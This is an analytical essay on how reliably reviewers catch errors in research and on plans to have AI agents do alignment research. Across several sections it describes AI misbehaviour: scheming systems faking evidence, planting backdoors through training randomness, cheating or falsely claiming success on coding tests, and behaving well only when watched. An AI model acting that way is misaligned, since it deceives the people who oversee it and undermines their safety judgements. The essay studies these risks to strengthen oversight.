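They estimated how much each part varied across about 6,000 scores. The variances were 1.28 for agreed quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once they had corrected for leniency, half the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share:

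1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50

Much of the disagreement between reviewers is a matter of taste, because they score novelty and importance as well as soundness, and people can reasonably differ about the first two. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of a paper on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48 percent of the answers, members said that the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they preferred the other committee's.

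In the more serious disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or an earlier paper with much the same idea, and the other missed it. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so a reader who saw only one set of reviews would have had no hint of a dispute. Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged the same paper in only three cases. This result is the most relevant to safety, because to raise such a concern a reviewer has to notice something that the form does not spell out.

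Agreement would not prove the committees right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly. They therefore followed the 2014 papers for seven years and compared their review scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22), and concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and a mistaken paper can be influential.

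### Errors that someone planted

To learn how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. Schroter and colleagues (2008) altered three reports of medical trials so that each contained nine major and five minor errors, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found on average between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors.

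Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps if the reviewers miss different things. Suppose each of three reviewers finds three errors out of nine. If every error is equally easy to find and the reviewers work independently, together they should find about 70 percent:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

But if three of the nine errors are obvious to everyone and the other six are invisible, thirty reviewers will find the same 33 percent as three reviewers. An average of three in nine fits both cases, so an editor deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

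Reviewers also miss what a report leaves out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, mentoring and feedback did not improve the reviews, although the results varied and the estimate was imprecise. In one of those trials, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript whether or not they had been trained.

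Some flaws in research would stay hidden however long a reviewer spent on the manuscript. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an auditor could detect four kinds of flaw in research by AI systems. With only the finished paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the code and the logs of what the system had done, it became significantly more accurate on all four. One of the flaws was running many analyses and reporting only the favourable ones. The unreported analyses appear in the log but not in the paper. The auditor was a classifier, so the experiment did not measure the skill of human reviewers, but they would also lack any information the paper leaves out.

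### Original authors reviewing AI agents

Reviewers might do better if they knew the subject thoroughly and had more than two hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged this to test AI agents. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, then had the original authors review the agents' work. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the questions.

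Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no help with the research. Both authors rejected the results. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one paper scored 2 and the other 1.

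The first question was whether a language model's personality can be treated as a position in a space of traits. A researcher can get a direction for formality, for example, by training a copy of the model to write formally and subtracting the original model's weights from the new ones. The agent did this for five traits and studied how the directions were related. David Africa, of the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed the result.

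The other question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate without warning when the data change. The alarm had to go off only when accuracy fell, and it had to use something specific to how these models work. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that beat simpler methods, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, reviewed that paper.

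| Paper | What the reviewer caught | What he needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | The main score counted words typical of a trait, after the agent had trained the model on text full of such words | Close reading of the method |
| Traits | The agent never compared its directions with the effect of training on ordinary instructions | Knowing which control the claim required |
| Traits | The model's failure to show harmful behaviour probably came from small, home-made training sets | Experience of how hard this behaviour is to produce |
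| Alarm | A few failed signals cannot show that every signal will fail | Logic |
| Alarm | The alarm that the agent recommended was an existing method, or part of one | Knowing two earlier papers |
| Alarm | The main text and an appendix described different procedures | Comparing the sections and knowing the method they referred to |
| Alarm | The agent had rebuilt a competing method, perhaps badly, although its code is public | Knowing that the code existed |

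A careful outsider might have found the circular score and the faulty inference, but someone new to the field would probably have missed the other problems. Nguyen also knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried do not work, so he accepted the agent's measurements but rejected its conclusion. A reviewer without that experience could have suspected a bug in the experiments, or accepted the conclusion because the experiments were sound.

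AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Each agent could request reviews from a fresh copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected that the traits were hand-picked and that six failed statistics did not rule out an advantage. But it listed such points among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", milder than the human ones. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell how accurate the AI reviewer was.

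The human reviewers' two correct rejections of clearly poor papers also do not show that they would have caught a subtle flaw in a good-looking one. The agents wrote so badly that both reviewers complained they could hardly tell what mattered. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way.

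Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators who study AI systems for a living to predict the results. Ten correctly expected the agents to show poor judgement by taking shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But most underestimated the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, whereas the agents resolved every technical problem except the one bug.

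A second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same failings, so the first result is less likely to be due to one model. The study still covers only two research questions, and several of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclose this and have released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public.

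The main lesson for judging research is that the reviewers' existing knowledge served as the answer key, much as clinicians' knowledge does in a sandwiching experiment. Alignment researchers will not have such reviewers when they judge an answer to a question that nobody has worked on.

### Five weaknesses compared

People who judge outputs and people who judge research both miss errors in what they don't examine. An evaluator who tries four test cases misses the bug that a fifth would reveal, and a conference reviewer misses a line of code that cuts off the story. Errors in research are easier to find because other people can open the code, repeat the experiment and change one part of it. Controls can also reveal errors. For example, tests on networks with random weights showed that some saliency maps did not depend on the model. But reviewers can rarely put in the effort these checks take.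 Each of Chandna and colleagues' corrected runs needed about eight high-end GPUs for three days, and the team could do only one run at a time, which is partly why two of the three settings remain untested.

*Persuasive presentation.* The 2024 evaluators believed invented statistics when a model presented them well. There is less evidence about research. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted a paper's citations better than their quality scores did. They suspect that clear writing raised both the confidence and the citations. If so, presentation affects expert reviewers too, though clarity also makes errors easier to find. Replication gives some protection because the result of a rerun does not depend on how well the original paper was written, but it gives less protection against a persuasive interpretation of that result.

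*Selection for approval.* Feedback training changes a model again and again in whatever direction earns approval, so it can find weaknesses in its evaluators that nobody knew about. A paper usually meets its reviewers only a few times. But researchers also choose what to submit, and they can submit again. In 2021 a rejected paper had about a 15 percent chance of acceptance by the other committee. If a weak paper had that chance at each of five conferences, independently, it would get in somewhere more often than not:

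1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

An AI system that can write hundreds of papers would have many more chances of getting one accepted, and readers might see only the accepted papers. The agents in the shadow evaluation already showed a mild form of this selection. They revised in response to reviews until their claims were harder to attack, without making the research much better.

Research can also be tested in ways that its author could not prepare for. Wen and colleagues did not know that another team would rerun their experiment with longer stories, so they could not have fitted their result to that test, even by accident. Developers would lose this protection if they rewarded AI systems for passing a particular replication, because the systems could then learn to fit their results to it.

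*Limited time.* Judging research differs most from judging outputs in how much time people have. The evaluators had three to ten minutes, the medical reviewers took about two hours, and the original authors had already worked on the question for months before writing their reviews. A community that adopts a method can keep examining it for years. This is the best reason to expect research evaluation to be more reliable. But more time doesn't guarantee better judgment. The students spent longer on the trained model's programs and still misjudged more of them. Time helps most when people use it to obtain new evidence, for example by rerunning an experiment instead of rereading the paper.

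A research field can share a bias, just as a group of raters can. Chandna and colleagues first read the 2024 paper as clearly demonstrating something AI safety researchers had long suspected. A result that fits what people already believe may get less scrutiny, though nobody has measured whether that happened here.

Rival critics are the usual remedy, because they have a reason to look for faults that supporters overlook. Kirgis and colleagues invite collaboration with people who disagree with them, and their own co-authors could not agree whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early idea. Cortes and Lawrence add that some inconsistency between reviewers can be useful, because if reviewers make different mistakes, a good paper of an unpopular kind will eventually find a committee that accepts it. Inconsistency also gives bad papers more chances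 of acceptance, so it is more welcome where a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong acceptance. For a method meant to detect dangerous behaviour, a wrong acceptance does more harm.

In all five comparisons, reading a paper alone gives little protection against errors. Experts with limited time miss most planted errors and often disagree with each other. Research evaluation becomes more reliable when people take steps that someone evaluating a single answer cannot take, or cannot repeat for a million answers.

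### What carries over to alignment research

Most of these measurements come from other kinds of research, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for alignment research. The NeurIPS committees were choosing papers for a conference. Researchers judging whether an oversight method works can ignore novelty and excitement, so they may disagree less than the committees did. The more relevant finding is that one committee sometimes found a serious flaw that the other had missed.

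Reviewers in the medical experiment had to find errors of method, which is closer to what alignment researchers need. Medical trials follow a familiar plan, and reviewers have standard lists of things to check. Alignment experiments vary much more, and their main weakness is often the choice of stand-in, which no checklist covers, so alignment reviewers might do worse. But alignment researchers can share their whole experiment as code and data, and another team can often repeat it in days, much faster than anyone could rerun a clinical trial.

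Detection rates for ordinary mistakes may also overstate how many flaws reviewers would catch if, as Leike warns, an AI system has a reason to include flaws that are hard for them to find.

The rerun of the 2024 experiment is the most relevant case because it directly concerns alignment research. It supports cautious optimism, because outsiders found the problem using only the published code, a strange pattern in the answers and some borrowed computing time. They could also recognise the problem once they saw it, since anyone can understand that a model cannot answer questions about a story it has not read.

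Years of follow-up will probably help alignment research less than they help medicine. Doctors who adopt a bad treatment may eventually see that patients do not recover, but developers who adopt a bad method for judging work that nobody can check may never see the errors it misses.

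## Plans to automate alignment research, and who would check the results

Some AI developers want AI systems to do most alignment research. Reviewers already miss errors in papers written by people, and they would have far more to read. Developers would also rely on some of this research to decide whether their next AI system is safe to release.

### The plan

Leike proposed the plan in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. His *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that people only have to build and align an AI system that can make faster progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. That system would then help them align its successor.

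In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from the same year, Leike explains why such a system should be easier to align than a general-purpose one. It could work without an internet connection, a lasting memory or long-term goals of its own. It could also be slow and expensive, because it wouldn't have to compete with other products. People would mistrust its work and discard anything they could not rigorously evaluate. He wanted them to be especially strict because a misaligned system could gain power through research that shapes the next generation of AI.

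One of Leike's safeguards relied on his view that the system would not need to run arbitrary code, but the agents in the 2026 experiments wrote their own code and used it to run hundreds of experiments.

OpenAI adopted the plan on a larger scale in 2023, when it formed a new team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do research about as well as a human, and to use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

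Carlsmith gave the fullest defence of automating alignment research in 2025. His target is AI that can safely do every part of the research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also align this less powerful AI, which would then help them finish sooner. The plan might work even if people could never have solved the problem alone.

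People could reach this target without what Carlsmith calls hand-off, where they no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. They could let the AI work and step in only when they found a problem, but they would have to be able to find the problems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers going further and letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, including making the strategic decisions. It recommends doing this, if at all, with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

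### Is research easier to check than to do?

The plan saves little human effort unless people can check research more easily than they can do it. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Most computer scientists believe that many problems, like sudoku, have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Football fans can tell which team is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

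This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees deciding at random would also have agreed on most papers. Leike claims only that the figure supports his principle for getting a paper into NeurIPS, though he also says in his talk that he expects the principle to hold for alignment research.

Leike also gives exceptions to the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is someone's real signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in the bottle, and many supplements are of poor quality. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. He also wonders whether code is still easier to check than to write when it is too dangerous to run.

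He replies to sceptics that human researchers need the principle too. If nobody can recognise good alignment research, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else to use the solution. A commenter on his first post answered that people may make honest mistakes but rarely choose a proposal because it looks secure when it isn't. Reviewers of human work therefore partly rely on trusting its author.

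Christiano, who helped to invent both RLHF and debate, agrees with Leike. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Christiano writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". But he also accepts that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. This weakens the comparison with engineering, where verification is easy partly because a bad bridge or engine eventually fails where engineers can see it.

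The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with both. He begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert cannot get the client to understand that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks outsourcing usually goes this way when people could not do the thinking themselves.

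In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that the same thing happens with ordinary shopping. He says most things in his house have flaws that make his life worse, and that he would have paid to avoid them had he known. For example, his neck has often become sore at a desk before he noticed that the screen was at a bad height. Because buyers don't look for such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI to be bad in ways just as hard to notice.

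Several readers objected that he had shown only that verification is often hard, while Leike and Christiano say that it is easier than generation. A person who overlooks a flaw in a chair would still find it much harder to build a better one.

### Somewhat easier, or reliable enough

In the 2022 discussion, Leike himself distinguished the weak claim that evaluating research is somewhat easier than producing it from the strong claim that people will recognise every bad proposal. If the strong claim were true, he wrote, developers could simply train an AI researcher on human approval, but he thought the claim was unlikely to hold. He added that rejecting a good proposal is tolerable, because the AI can always write more, but accepting a bad one is not. He hoped the weaker claim would be enough, with AI assistants helping people find flaws they would miss alone.

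*Note on something from the superalignment section* points out that even if evaluation is slightly easier than generation, this may not make much difference to whether alignment research can be automated. For example, a reviewer who can pick out terrible papers but can't tell adequate ones from excellent ones has an advantage over the author, but not a very useful one.

Wentworth tried to show how bad the problem could be by counting. The argument was that of all possible ten-page proposals that would look good to a reviewer, only a tiny fraction would also be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers of 2^200 persuasive proposals and 2^100 correct ones. An AI picking at random from the persuasive proposals would find a correct one only once in 2^100 attempts. Longer reviews would rule out more of the bad proposals,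 but even if five years of study reduced the persuasive ones to 2^150, only about one in a million billion of them would be correct.

Christiano replied that this argument would apply to human research as well, since most of the persuasive proposals a person could write are also wrong. People do not pick at random from everything that sounds persuasive, and an AI system would not have to either. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the AI would find it easier to fool the reviewer or to do good work. He says fooling the reviewer is obviously easier in short evaluations, but he expects good work to become easier quite quickly in long ones, where well-informed critics point out holes.

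The evidence on reviewers gives this view some support. People who had a few minutes to check each answer often approved wrong ones. Researchers who reran a published experiment found a serious problem that its reviewers had missed, though nobody had hidden that problem on purpose.

Wentworth made a better argument in the 2024 discussion. He wrote that if a system has even one property that is essential for safety and hard to verify, people cannot safely outsource the work of aligning it. Reviewers who misjudged that property could approve a dangerous system even if they were right about nearly everything else. His examples include strategic deception, and whether the system's idea of a human being matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

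The plan therefore depends on a claim between the weak and strong ones. Reviewers can let some bad research through, but they must catch nearly all the errors that would lead developers to release a dangerous system.

### Considering where the research came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which considers how the AI produced it. Reviewers can use both. He gives the example of a detective listening to a suspect's alibi. She believes the suspect partly because his story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts he could invent such a story. A superintelligence could invent one, so the same story from it would be very weak evidence.

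Similarly, a manager's code review might catch every honest mistake but miss a deliberately hidden bug. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the programmer. People often have such reasons to trust a colleague, but fewer to trust an AI system.

Carlsmith suggests two ways to assess an AI system's work when developers cannot check it directly. They could study how the system's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they cannot. For example, they might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they cannot mark. They could also use interpretability to find out whether the system is trying to do the work well.

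An AI system that is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate) could fake much of this evidence. Even without scheming, both approaches rely on alignment research that people have to evaluate. The physics example uses one kind of success to predict another, as the weak-to-strong experiments do. Researchers can also easily misread a model's internals, as they did with saliency maps. Process-focused evaluation gives reviewers more evidence, but they still have to judge the quality of that evidence.

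### Metrics, experiments and arguments

How well people can evaluate research depends partly on the kind of research it is. Carlsmith calls work with a clear numerical target "number-go-up" research. In both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, for example, the agents worked towards a score. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith bases these categories on how people can check an idea, so he does not count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a huge conceptual advance. Physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

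He is optimistic about automating the experimental parts of alignment research, partly because people have a good record of judging normal science. Alignment researchers are also in some ways better placed than physicists or biologists, because they can change any part of a model, repeat an experiment as often as they like and often get results as fast as a computer can produce them. Companies also want AI that can do biology and engineering, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

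Carlsmith sees limits to this comfort, because a company that misjudges research into making AI more capable may waste a training run and have to start again, but one that misjudges research into whether a powerful system is safe may not get another chance. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that capabilities research eventually faces objective tests such as revenue, while people have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether alignment research has succeeded. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

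The boundary between experimental and conceptual research is also less clear than Carlsmith's categories suggest. He lists the 2023 weak-to-strong study as experimental, and most of it is, but the importance of its results depends on how a superhuman model would respond to human errors, which no experiment has settled. Much of the hardest judgement in alignment research comes at the end of an experimental paper, where the researchers extend their conclusions beyond what they tested. Carlsmith accepts a version of this when he says that arguing that a system is safe is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to fit the evidence together.

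He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. This could work well if people can judge experiments on evaluation methods more reliably than they can judge conceptual arguments directly.

### How honest AI researchers could still mislead people

In the 2024 discussion, a reader who shared Christiano's view defended the plan by considering what happens if AI systems become twice as smart as people. If people have failed to align those systems, the reader argued, more research by people alone is unlikely to help much. If people have succeeded, the systems can only improve the chances of aligning the next generation.

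Bowkis and colleagues describe a case that this dilemma leaves out, in which AI agents are not scheming and can do useful research, but their work contains errors that nobody notices. Developers then become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

Developers need automated alignment research to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of how likely a new model is to be dangerously misaligned. The estimate has to be low before they release the model. It also has to be well calibrated, meaning that if developers assessed many models as having a 1 percent risk, about one in a hundred should turn out to be dangerous.

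Each agent that passed its assessment would help people assess its successor, so the assessment would also have to predict whether people could check the new agent's research. Mistakes could accumulate. If each assessment had a 5 percent chance of passing a dangerous agent, and these chances were independent, the risk of at least one such mistake in five generations would be about 23 percent.

Since nobody can safely test a powerful model in situations where it could do serious harm, researchers have to judge how much they can infer about its behaviour there from proxies, such as tests of honesty. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not every fuzzy task is hard to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognise a bus, even though it is difficult to define one exactly.

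Scientists have got such judgements wrong before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such errors because researchers build on a mistaken idea and discover that it doesn't work. Alignment researchers cannot safely rely on this process, because they might not discover a mistaken safety assessment until the dangerous system is in use.

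All of this applies to human researchers too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI-written research to be worse:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under examination that it was being tested.
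- Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Reviewers may have to hurry because agents produce so much work.
- Some correct solutions may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Current evidence supports some of these reasons better than others. Agents in both of Anthropic's studies sometimes settled on much the same ideas, which is a sign that they think alike. Agents also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

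So far, though, people can often catch these errors. The original authors who reviewed two AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues rejected both, and Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods fairly easy to understand. The prediction that errors will become much harder to find is plausible, but it rests mainly on an argument about how training works.

### Ten results and one shared assumption

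An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, all ten could be misleading at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose developers begin with a 50 percent chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, so a pass favours safety by 2 to 1. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent had only one chance in 2^10, or 1,024, of doing this, and the remaining risk is:

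1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1 percent

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being false. If it is false, the tests reveal nothing because every agent passes them. A scheming agent could then pass all ten either because the assumption is false or because it is true and the agent was lucky:

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 / 1,024) ≈ 0.201

A safe agent passes all ten whether or not the assumption is true, so the remaining risk is:

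0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17 percent

Developers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170. A reviewer could check each paper and find nothing wrong, because each correctly reports what happened in its test.

Ten more papers that relied on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 17 percent. One test that did not rely on it and favoured safety by 2 to 1 would reduce the risk to about 9 percent. Research that lowered the chance of the assumption being false from 20 percent to 5 percent would reduce the risk to about 5 percent. Developers can therefore choose much better experiments if they know what their evidence has in common, but someone has to notice the assumption and judge how likely it is to be false.

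The dependencies in real evidence would be harder to work out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once.

Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers, but then they would have to trust whoever chose the papers. They could also use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which others and how strongly. Such a network would give the right answer in the example above if the person drawing it included the shared assumption.

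### Asking the staff

For now, people combine the evidence themselves. Bowkis and colleagues say people may even do this implicitly, through surveys of research staff. Their example is a survey on internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, reported in the model's February 2026 system card, which is Anthropic's public report on its abilities and risks.

There are good reasons to ask the staff. People who use a model every day see it do real work, and they may notice behaviour that no benchmark covers. But colleagues also use similar tools, read the same internal reports and discuss the model with each other, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If n people give estimates and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging the estimates is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

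n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the survey is worth about three independent opinions if it includes 20 people, and only about 3.3 if it includes 100. The correlation in a real survey could be higher or lower, but asking more colleagues does little to correct a mistake that most of them share.

Developers could get better judgements from the same people by having them answer separately and give reasons before discussing the question. In the Delphi method, a similar procedure that Bowkis and colleagues mention as a way to improve human judgement, experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. This makes a senior colleague's opinion less likely to decide the result. It cannot help if the model behaves well whenever staff are watching, because none of them will have seen the problem.

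### Training AI systems to judge research

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to produce agents that can do these difficult tasks reliably. One is to train an agent on a related task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But the existing tests may not measure honesty very well, in which case the agent could become excellent at predicting their results without learning what developers wanted, and they would miss the problem because its score was high.

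The other approach is scalable oversight. A debate, for example, could divide the safety assessment into smaller questions for people to judge. Some of these would still be difficult, such as how well results from a deliberately misaligned small model apply to a larger one. Dividing the assessment is still useful as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original one.

Combining the answers is a bigger problem. Debate was designed for arguments whose conclusion follows logically if each smaller claim is true, but a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may depend on each other. In the ten-paper example, a judge could correctly approve every paper and still conclude that the risk was 0.1 percent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of scalable oversight do not handle this well and call for new ones that do.

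*Training AI to do alignment research* proposes training agents to seek the truth, so that they improve their own beliefs as well as the best human researchers do and report their findings as faithfully. Developers would then not have to train agents to agree with people who may be wrong. As an example of why this is needed, the post cites a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI would advance, in which many readers could not tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right. Developers will still need some questions with known answers to test whether the training has worked.

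Reviewers could also have less to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and that another read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed studies would score higher if the predictions were more accurate. This could help people keep up, and it would leave fewer pieces of evidence to combine. But if the original research were wrong, the condensed studies would score well for repeating its mistakes.

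### Testing reviewers on finished research

The most direct way to find out whether people can judge AI-written research is to test them on research whose conclusions are already known. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, looks for them. This would show which kinds of error the second team misses, as the medical journal experiment did for reviewers of human-written papers. But errors an agent plants on instruction may be easier to find than those that survive years of training on human approval.

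Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. also recommend using finished research that the AI has not seen. In Carlsmith's example, developers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to work with the system. If the physicists reached the same conclusions as the string theorists, that would be good evidence that people can use AI to answer research questions they could not judge alone. Bowkis et al. suggest choosing projects that ended after the model's training data did. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project and compare its later work with the human team's.

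These tests come closer to real research than most stand-in experiments because researchers actually faced the difficulties involved. They could also fill a gap in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose reviewers had written the original papers and so already knew the answers. A new study could give the same AI-written papers to reviewers who had not worked on the question, with and without AI help, and compare their verdicts with the original reviewers'.

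Newer models have usually seen more recent research, so fewer finished projects remain for testing them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models for some experiments, which gives researchers more projects but tells them less about the newest agents. Having few projects also limits what a good result can show. If reviewers judged 50 flawed projects and approved none of them, researchers could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of wrong approvals was below about 6 percent.

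The test's answers may also be wrong. Reviewers accepted the 2024 experiment on feedback training, so a test built soon afterwards might have treated its conclusion as correct. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing results that other teams had replicated. But this would favour questions that people can settle, which may be easier to judge than the questions they most need AI for.

Even a good supply of finished papers would mostly test whether people can judge one result at a time. To test whether agents can combine evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having them forecast groups of related events, such as election results in neighbouring regions, where the same polling error can spoil every forecast. Researchers would know the true results and could measure whether an agent had allowed for the connection. They would still have to decide how closely the links between elections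 resemble the links between papers about an AI system's safety.
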